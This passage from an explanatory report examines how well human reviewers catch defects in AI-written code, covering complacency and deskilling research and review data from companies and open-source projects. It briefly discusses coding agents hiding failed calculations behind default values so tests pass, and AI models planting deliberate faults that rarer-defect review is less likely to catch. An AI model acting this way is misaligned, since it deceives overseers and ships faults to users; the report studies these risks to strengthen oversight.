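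Reviewers can also use AI, but evidence on whether this improves the quality and speed of review is mixed, according to Newman and colleagues. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. They worked alone, with a review by GPT-4, or with a list supposedly written by an AI, in which the researchers had included every planted problem.

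Developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 raised. Its help increased the number of minor problems they reported but not the number of serious ones, and it saved them no time. GPT-4 is much weaker than current models, so the finding that it didn't help with serious problems is out of date. The results from the complete list should hold up better, because the list imitated a tool that finds all the planted problems. Even with that list, reviewers saved no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They also looked mainly at the places mentioned in the list.

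Reviewers who worked alone commented on very different parts of the code, which makes a second reviewer valuable. If two people each catch 35% of the defects and their misses are independent, together they catch 58%. If both start from the same AI review, they will probably look in the same places and miss the same defects, so the second person adds much less. A company could avoid this by having at least one person read the code before seeing the AI's comments, but it would lose any reading time the comments might have saved that person.

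### How far the results apply at work

Reviewers at work usually know the code, can question its author and have more at stake. These advantages should help them do better than the participants in these experiments, who read unfamiliar code so that nobody would have an unfair advantage. The participants' situation is closest to that of an engineer who has just taken over a laid-off colleague's part of the system. But in the experiment by Baum and colleagues, the change contained everything needed to spot each defect, whereas the engineer who takes over the payment code has to know, or find out, that a refund system exists.

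None of these experiments compared people who knew a codebase with people who didn't, so they don't measure what a company loses when people who know its code leave. The closest evidence is about familiarity with a type of flaw. Braz and colleagues found that reviewers caught the well-known flaw three times as often as the obscure one with the same cause. Knowing a particular system may matter more or less than knowing a type of flaw.

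Other features of the experiments make reviewers look better than they are. Participants were volunteers, and the 37 who dropped out of the study by Baum and colleagues during the large reviews had, on average, done worse on the small change than those who stayed. Defects are also far more common in the experiments than in real work. The 31-line change had three, and one participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". A reviewer who has just found two faults has good reason to look for a third. At work, most changes contain nothing serious, and people tend to become less watchful when faults are rare.

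These biases run in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger. As a working estimate, one careful reviewer catches a little over half of the defects in a small change and about a third of those in a large one, though this varies widely between people. Reviewers need both time and experience with the kind of mistake in the code, and time is easier to replace. A company whose code has tripled can in principle split it into smaller changes and pay for more hours of reading. But more hours would probably have done little for the 45 reviewers who looked at the vacation code twice and never thought of a negative number, because they needed a colleague who had seen that kind of mistake before.

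## Experiments on complacency and the loss of skill

Developers mostly learn what mistakes look like by writing code, watching it fail and fixing it. Coding agents now do much of that work and leave people to check the result. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same change in factories and cockpits. The operator of an automated chemical plant is left with the jobs that the engineer couldn't automate, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But the operator no longer runs the plant every day, and so loses the practice that both jobs require.

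### Bainbridge's argument

An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that this skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched the machine for a long time may handle the controls like a novice. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than normal.

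Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. One traditional remedy is to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A required approval on a pull request has the same weakness, because a reviewer can approve a change without understanding it.

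Automation can also hide a fault while it develops. A controller that compensates for a leak holds the readings steady until it no longer can. Coding agents can do this too, for example by making a program substitute a default value whenever a calculation fails. The tests then pass, and nobody learns that the calculation is wrong.

Part of Bainbridge's argument applies less to code review. A plant operator may have only seconds to act, and needs to know the current state of the process. Some operators came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. A code reviewer can take a day, reread the code and run it. An engineer repairing a failing payment system at 3 a.m. is in a situation much closer to the plant operator's, especially if an AI agent wrote the system and the colleague who understood it has left.

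Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people noticed more of an automated system's failures after they had briefly done its job themselves. A software company could have its engineers write some of the code or repair staged failures, but either would take working hours that the agents were supposed to save.

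### Complacency when the machine is usually right

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people monitor an automated system. They ran two experiments, with 40 people in all, on a simplified flight simulator. In the first, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. When the routine missed a fault, the participant was supposed to notice and respond. For some participants, the routine caught a constant 56% or 88% of faults throughout four half-hour sessions. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

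People with the constant routine noticed about 33% of its failures, and people with the changing routine noticed about 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they detected failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. So people in the first experiment could probably have seen the failures they missed, but their attention was on the steering and the fuel. A reviewer who also has her own code to finish is in a similar position.

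The result also suggests that a coding agent's predictability matters as well as its quality. Reviewers may become more complacent with a consistently decent agent than with an erratic one. This is another reason for a company to plant known faults in its review queue. Bainbridge opposed deliberately making a machine fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. That objection seems weaker for code, where some distrust is useful and the company can remove planted faults before release.

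Moray and Inagaki (2000) question the word "complacency" in *Attention and Complacency*. They argue that missed failures alone don't show that someone was careless, because a person with several jobs ought to look less often at the one that rarely goes wrong. To show carelessness, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal operator would have looked. Bartolucci and Vivo's ideal reviewer, who leaves some risky changes unread when the queue is long, would also miss failures. If reviewers are already dividing their attention sensibly, they need fewer competing tasks, and telling them to be more careful won't help much.

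Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't cure complacency. It also concluded that automation bias affects experts and teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. People with this bias follow a machine's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

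One of the individual experiments is slightly more encouraging about training. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but didn't help them notice problems that the machine had failed to flag. Pairs of people did no better than individuals.

Making people answerable for their decisions may reduce the errors they make with automation. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that participants using an automated aid made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), trying to make professional pilots accountable in a flight simulator made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the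 automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by searching the data afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier work by Mosier's group in support of comprehension audits. The people responsible for a piece of work must explain it to independent auditors without help from AI, and development pauses if they can't. This would probably do more than requiring a named approver, because someone who fails an audit finds out immediately, while a reviewer who skims the code usually gets no feedback.

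### Rare defects

People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping objects, in images like those from a baggage scanner. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, partly because people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner.

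*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) challenged the result. When people could correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that many misses were slips by people who had got into a rhythm of pressing "no". But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder images and found that people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

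The effect also appears among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known cancers to the ordinary workload of a clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when the same cases appeared in a test set in which half of the patients had cancer.

If code review works the same way, reviewers will miss a larger share of defects as AI-written code improves, though they may miss fewer in total. Suppose they missed defects at the rates in the baggage experiment. If 10% of 1,000 changes were defective, reviewers would miss 16 of the 100 defects. If 1% were defective, they would miss three of the ten. The share missed would almost double, but the number reaching users would fall by about 80%.

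Complacency can do only limited further damage at the imaginary company, because review there already misses 72% of defects after the layoff and the switch to agents. If the defect rate fell from 5% to below 3.6%, fewer defects would escape than now, even if reviewers caught nothing. To get back to its original 23 escapes a month, the company would need a defect rate of 1.1% with review as it is, or 0.77% with no effective review. For ordinary mistakes, then, the quality of the code matters far more than whether reviewers grow complacent.

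Better models make fewer accidental mistakes, but they don't make sabotage rarer unless they are also less likely to attempt it. If one change in 10,000 still contains a deliberate fault as accidental defects become less common, a reviewer will have read more clean changes before she reaches it, so she is more likely to miss it. The same may be true of severe defects that depend on rare circumstances, if better models mostly remove simple mistakes. A company could therefore have fewer defects escape review overall while becoming less likely to catch sabotage.

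### Learning to code with AI

The experiments on attention tested people who had the skill to notice the failure. AI may also stop people from acquiring that skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 developers as they learned Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Such code is prone to timing errors like the one that lets a customer spend a gift card twice. All of them used Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio.

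The researchers randomly gave half of the developers an AI assistant, which could write a complete answer to both tasks. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes. The developers then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, on reading code and on finding errors in it. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, whose staff and fellowship programme produced the study. (The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

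The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. The median developer in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and more of the errors in the group without AI required an understanding of Trio. If this explanation is right, people using a better assistant would learn even less, because they would run into fewer errors.

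How people used the assistant seemed to make a large difference:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
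| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Asking for explanations may help developers protect their skills, but this finding doesn't establish that, because the participants chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny. Before relying on this finding, a company would need an experiment that assigned people to each way of using AI.

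In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the blogger jenniferplusplus calls the study weak but its findings interesting, which seems fair. The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. The researchers paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to learn the library, Trio. At work, the same people might use Trio again the next day and learn it then. In the first two pilot studies, at least a quarter of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, but the researchers then changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. The main result probably holds for a first hour with a new library, but it doesn't show that developers lose skills they already have.

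The closest follow-up is *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 computer science students built a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe. Some students got a coding agent that edited their files directly. The rest got a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower when they had to answer questions about their own code without looking at it.

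The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better because they started from a more complete game, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that. Students who automatically accepted the agent's edits tended to understand less. The students preferred the agent even though they reported understanding their code less well.

This supports Shen and Tamkin's result with a different task and a tool closer to current coding agents. It is also relevant to the first check on AI-written code, the engineer's own reading before opening a pull request. But for some of the questions, students had to remember which functions their program contained, while a reviewer can look at the code. Agent users were not clearly worse at predicting how the site would behave if a piece of code changed, which is the type of question closest to a reviewer's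 work.

Developers at work also seem to get less of the practice that builds these skills. Those surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that when they work with AI, they use a debugger less, review fewer pull requests and more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. (A debugger runs a program step by step to show where it goes wrong.) They also reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before, so they still get practice handling errors. The survey recorded developers' impressions of their own work and did not test their skills.

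### Skills that experts already have

The best-known evidence that AI erodes existing skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was on only some days, and the researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

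The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning that other factors might have influenced the findings. Workload is one possible factor, since the data contain 795 eligible examinations from the first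 period and 1,382 from the second, including those with AI. If the doctors were busier, they may have searched less carefully, as an overloaded code reviewer might.

The Hospitalist reports that the researchers were surprised to find a larger fall at centres with higher starting rates. This could mean that good doctors have more skill to lose. The same pattern would also appear if some centres had high rates by chance in the first period and then returned to normal. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare for this to be certain.

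In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more benign reading. They suggest that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths turn their attention to other parts of the examination, such as inspecting blind spots. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't maintain the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice without it. Another letter about the study cites eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes moved around less when AI was helping. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for proper trials.

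Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may instead have developed a habit of waiting for the marker to appear, which should be easier to reverse. If so, the study is better evidence that complacency carries over to days without AI than that the doctors lost ability.

A later trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly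 better or worse at the end than at the start.

The Norwegian trial tracked doctors for longer, but it also had no comparison group, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. It counted only larger polyps, so it could have missed a decline in detecting small ones. Its results for experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a moderate decline to a slight improvement. The AI didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. The evidence from colonoscopy is too weak to establish that AI makes experts worse.

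In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. Code review is almost entirely mental work, so it may be more like the skills that faded.

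### Pilots, doctors and code reviewers

People in the flight-simulator experiments had to catch a failure while it was on the screen, but a reviewer can return to the code later. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display is therefore weak evidence of how long someone can usefully read code. The comparison does hold for competing demands on attention. Reviewers also have other tasks, and these usually have deadlines that careful reading lacks.

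Doctors who read scans are a closer match for code reviewers, because they examine separate cases, set their own pace and rarely learn at once whether they were right. But they look for things that resemble what they have seen before. A defect like the clash between gift cards and refunds looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the rest of the system, so making reviewers less complacent would not help them find it.

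Airlines and hospitals also do more to protect skill. Pilots have to pass regular simulator checks, and the Polish centres recorded what each doctor found. Most software companies have no equivalent test for reviewers, and a defect they miss may surface months later, when nobody remembers who approved the code. Complacency could therefore go uncorrected for longer in software than in the settings where researchers have measured it. Code review probably has effects in the same direction, but there is little basis for assuming they are the same size.

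### The supply of future reviewers

Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Most of today's senior engineers similarly learned by writing code themselves. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a "skill pipeline problem" in software. AI is best at the routine work that companies used to give to new graduates, so companies hire fewer of them, and those they hire may learn less because AI tools are everywhere. Someone who started in 2025 would not normally do senior work until 2030 to 2035, so a shortage of senior engineers would take years to appear.

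That delay makes the problem hard to correct. Suppose a company has 100 expert reviewers and loses 10% of them each year, while ten juniors a year become experts after seven years of work. It then cuts junior hiring by 65%, the fall that SignalFire found at major technology companies. For seven years, the number of experts stays at 100. After that, only 3.5 new experts arrive each year, and five years later the company has about 73. If it never restores hiring, the number eventually falls to 35. If it restores hiring as soon as the shortage begins, the number still falls to about 66 before it recovers, because the company hired fewer juniors in each of the previous seven years.

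Weaker learning would make this worse. If only four in five juniors reached the old standard, the long-run number would be 28 instead of 35. The experiments by Shen and Tamkin and by Balepur and colleagues make such a loss plausible, but they lasted hours, and people have many chances to catch up over a career. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* also cites a ten-week experiment by Jošt and colleagues (2024) with 32 undergraduates, in which those who relied more on AI learned less. This is a correlation, and weaker students may have relied on AI more because they needed more help.

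The shortage might never happen. Automated review could improve enough by the 2030s that companies need fewer human experts, or juniors could use AI to study more code than their predecessors saw. In the meantime, a company can hire experienced engineers laid off elsewhere, although they will need time to learn its systems. The whole industry can't rely on this indefinitely, because those engineers will eventually retire. A company that trains juniors bears the cost for years, and a competitor can then hire them away, so each company has a reason to leave the training to others.

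## What company and open-source records show since AI adoption

GitHub and similar systems record who opened each pull request, who approved it, how long approval took and what people wrote about it, so researchers can study how review changed once AI began to write the code. These records cover years of ordinary work, while the experiments on reviewers mostly lasted a few hours. But approvals and comments are only indirect evidence of how carefully reviewers read the code, and the records leave out defects that nobody noticed.

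### Separating the effect of AI from other changes

After an engineer starts using AI, her output may rise for unrelated reasons, such as a deadline. Researchers often account for this with a method called difference-in-differences. If she goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while colleagues who don't use AI go from 20 to 24, researchers attribute six of her ten extra requests to AI and assume the other four would have happened anyway. When people or companies adopt AI at different times, researchers can use a staggered version of the method, which compares those who have adopted it with those who haven't yet.

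The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount had neither adopted AI. It also can't measure a change that affects adopters and non-adopters alike, such as a company turning on automated review for all its code or laying off a fifth of its reviewers, because comparing the groups cancels out the effect.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He, Agarwal and colleagues, studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. It gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

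The company reached its target in the tenth month. He and colleagues attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at about the same time, so the researchers can't tell from their staggered design whether AI caused it. Reviewers face all of the extra changes, whatever the cause.

By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 and 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Substantive reviews, in which a person writes at least one comment, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. These are simple trends at one company, with no comparison group.

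The percentages alone don't show how the number of pull requests changed, because the total grew so much. The table converts them into numbers of pull requests for every 100 the company handled in early 2025. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages and the growth in volume.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
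| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People at the company commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, while the number of changes that nobody but the author had to look at grew ninefold.

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Three a month is so few that careful reading can hardly have filled her time. But the developers were also writing about twice as many pull requests of their own, under a target that counted only merged ones. Competing work is probably a large part of the explanation, as it was for the people in the flight simulator who missed faults on the engine gauges.

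A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read every line and found nothing to say, or seen that a bot had already raised the problem (bots wrote about half of all comments at the company). Comments might also become rarer because the code improved. But people wrote about 9% more comments on changes labelled as AI-written than on the same author's other changes in the same month, after adjusting for size. This makes it less likely that reviewers commented less because AI-written code needed fewer comments.

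Review also slowed. Before the volume of changes rose, 90% of the changes that got a substantive review were merged or closed within about 63 hours of the first commit. That figure climbed to about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged changes, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more and more of them skipped substantive review, not because reviewers had caught up. Late in the period, the company also began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

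This company was unusually well placed to raise output with AI because it had unlimited access to the tools and many new repositories (each holding the code for one project). He et al. regard their estimates of the gain as an upper bound for the industry. The strain on the company's reviewers may also be near the upper end for the industry.

### Whether more defects got through

He and his colleagues found no sign that engineers had to undo or repair more of their changes, as we would expect if weaker review had let many more defects through. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests.

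The researchers also checked how often the developer who made a change opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. Developers did so after 45.5% of changes, and 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled ones. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a request for a new feature after AI-labelled changes, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers estimated the remaining difference at 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

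This is reasonable evidence against widespread, obvious breakage, but both measures could miss subtle defects. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting or fixing it. If a bug lets customers spend a gift card twice, the company may not find out until an accountant compares the books months later, after the one-week window has closed (the researchers also tried two weeks). The repair also wouldn't count if a colleague made it or if the author made it in another repository. A fault planted by a saboteur wouldn't lead to a revert or a fix while it lay dormant.

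The comparison of follow-up fixes helps show whether AI-written changes need more repair than others, but it is very weak evidence of whether the company's reviewers were missing more than they used to. It sets AI-labelled changes against other changes by the same author in the same month, and both kinds were about equally likely to get a human review. If review became weaker for all code, defects would rise in both groups and the difference between them would stay near zero. The trend in reverts does compare earlier with later periods, but engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert.

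The estimate is also imprecise, since its reported p-value implies a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. At the imaginary company, escaped defects rose from 2.3% of changes to 3.6%. A 1.3-point gap between AI-labelled and other changes would be within that margin, even if every defect were fixed within a week.

However, He and colleagues estimate that at the company's April 2026 level of AI use, there were 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer as there would have been without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing faults in new AI-written code. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's bug reports. AI also writes more consistent pull request titles, which makes its bug fixes easier to count, though this doesn't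 seem to explain the whole difference.

The main reason to expect harm from weaker review is research from before AI wrote much code. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process scientific and medical images. They asked whether review coverage (the share of changes that people review) and participation (how actively people take part in those reviews) were linked to defects found after release. Bodkin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that participation predicts quality after release.

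Coverage and commenting both fell at the company that doubled its output, so on this evidence its defects should have increased. But McIntosh and colleagues observed existing projects rather than running an experiment. Code that gets little review may also be written in a hurry or understood by few people, and either could cause defects. People wrote the code in those projects, and it got little of the automated review that now covers most of the company's changes. How well automated review can make up for the decline depends on its quality, which the company's data don't measure.

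### Slower review at hundreds of companies

A single company with a public target may be unusual. Chen and Stratton have much broader data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of their study covers about 300 million events, such as commits, approvals and meetings, involving some 700,000 workers at about 700 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, using a staggered difference-in-differences design.

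The study looked separately at coding agents and at simpler coding assistants, which suggest code as a person types or asks questions. Assistants had small effects on the amount of code. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and projects that teams marked as complete in Jira, a widely used work-tracking system. Neither count rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether tasks had instead become larger, the researchers trained a program to predict how long each one would take an engineer. The average prediction didn't change.

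Review seems to have held up much of the extra code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI affects both the quantity and the quality of the code developers submit. If they submit more code and it is worse, reviewers have more changes to check and each takes more work. For example, if pull requests rise by 23% and each needs 10% more reviewing time, the firm needs 35% more hours of review. Until the firm adds those hours, faster coding does little to increase the amount of work it finishes.

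The November 2026 revision of the study covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms, with data to August 2026, according to Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026). Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports that agents now increase the number of pull requests by 35.7% and completed tasks by 13.7%, although the second effect is only borderline statistically significant. The August version had narrowly ruled out an increase in completed tasks that large. The estimate may have risen because agents improved during the additional five months.

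At the average firm in this sample, the time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Reviewers at the company with the doubling target, by contrast, were commenting on a shrinking share of changes. Woodruff had written days earlier that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it without much thought. He withdrew the claim after reading the revised study.

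The difference probably comes largely from how fast the volume grew. In Chen and Stratton's revised estimates, work on coding fell by 22.7% and work on review rose by 43.4%. If these figures are comparable with the 35.7% growth in pull requests, review work per pull request rose by about 6% (1.434 ÷ 1.357). The firms used time AI saved on writing code to read more of it, which is the optimistic possibility in Gans and Goldfarb's economic model. The other company had 210% more pull requests to handle, and its target gave engineers a reason to approve one another's work quickly.

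The average firm could move hours from writing code to reviewing the extra code because it still employed the engineers whose time AI had saved. Replacing them with outsiders would be hard. In the revised study, someone who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, according to Woodruff. He concludes that a company's capacity for review depends on how many people understand each part of its system, so hiring can't raise it quickly. By the same reasoning, a layoff could lower that capacity faster than the drop in headcount suggests.

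Woodruff also argues that the gap between code written and work finished shows that review is working, because reviewers are sending poor changes back. The rise in revisions partly supports this. But the gap would also appear if good changes were waiting in line, or if developers were writing code that nobody needed. Longer reviews could mean that reviewers were finding more faults, or that AI-written changes were harder to understand. Timestamps alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

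The revised study found no significant change in bug reports per developer, though its estimate was a slight decrease. Bug reports are better evidence on defects than the reverts at the single company, because anyone can file one at any time. They still miss unreported defects, and Woodruff notes that the study has no data on outages. One engineer the researchers interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company required senior approval for such code. Woodruff also suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

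In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar loss between writing and release in separate data. Quartz (2026) reports that the latest tools increased lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%, in a sample of more than 100,000 developers. Demirer and colleagues estimate that human effort and AI are poor substitutes for each other, so more of one is worth much less without more of the other. They attribute the loss to human bottlenecks in general. Review is an obvious candidate, but deciding what to build and preparing a release also take people's time.

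The delay gives companies a strong financial reason to speed up review. Woodruff reports a five-year simulation from the revised Harvard study in which software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Any five-year forecast about AI deserves little confidence, but it seems right that faster review would raise output. Woodruff worries that managers will set targets for approval times or let AI approve more changes. Either step would shorten the recorded review queue as much as real improvements in review would.

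### Open-source AI projects, and how to average them

Companies rarely publish their review records, but anyone can inspect those of open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public repositories belonging to organizations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. The researchers counted a merged change as reviewed if a person other than its author gave it a formal review within eight weeks.

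They divided changes into those with traces of AI use, those without, and those from 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They call these accounts fleet operators because such volumes suggest automation, but they did not check what the accounts submitted. The fleet operators' share of merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

The table gives the share of merged changes that a person reviewed in March 2024 and June 2026. The results depend heavily on how one averages the projects.

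| | Every change counts equally | Projects weighted by contributors | Only projects active throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 78% → 79% | 74% → 78% | 78% → 82% |
| Traces of AI | 71% in June 2026 | 78% in June 2026 | 75% in June 2026 |
| Fleet accounts | 48% → 20% | 43% → 44% | 49% → 44% |

When every change counts equally, people review AI-written changes less often than others, and review of fleet accounts has collapsed. A repository that merges thousands of unreviewed changes has a large influence on these figures. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weight each repository by its number of core contributors, the gap between changes with and without traces of AI disappears, and the rate for fleet accounts hardly moves. (The weighted figures for fleet accounts are very uncertain, because they come from fewer than 70 repositories.)

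The last column again counts every change equally but includes only the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter of the study. In this group, the rate for fleet accounts falls only slightly. Most of the apparent collapse therefore comes from repositories that were new or had been inactive in early 2024, while projects that already reviewed changes regularly largely continued to do so.

The averages in the last two columns are the better guide to whether established teams have given up review, and they mostly have not. The first column is better for tracking the number of unreviewed changes entering open-source AI software, which has grown a great deal. None of the three averages accounts for how many people use the code or how much damage a fault could do.

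The decline in comments is more consistent. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments on specific lines of code per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 on changes with no trace of AI and 1.4 on changes with some trace of it. In repositories active throughout the period, the figures were 2.1 and 1.5, so new projects explain little of the fall. Comments also fell on changes with no trace of AI, but that group includes some AI-written code that went undetected, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

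For reviewed changes with no trace of AI, roughly two-thirds of the fall in comments per line came from the changes getting larger, and one-third from reviewers writing fewer comments on each. Counts published by Bodkin and colleagues imply that these changes averaged about 370 lines and 1.4 comments in early 2024, and about 600 lines and 1.1 comments in June 2026. Changes with traces of AI were longer, averaging about 770 lines, but also got 1.1 comments.

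These averages include files that programs generated, which few people would comment on, and a few enormous changes can raise them considerably. Even so, the averages are consistent with the experiment by Baum and colleagues, in which reviewers found a smaller share of the defects in larger changes. If reviewers give each change about the same attention regardless of length, larger changes will let more defects through even where review coverage hasn't fallen. Comments are an imperfect measure of this attention, so Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline as a warning sign to follow up with comprehension audits.

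### More complicated code

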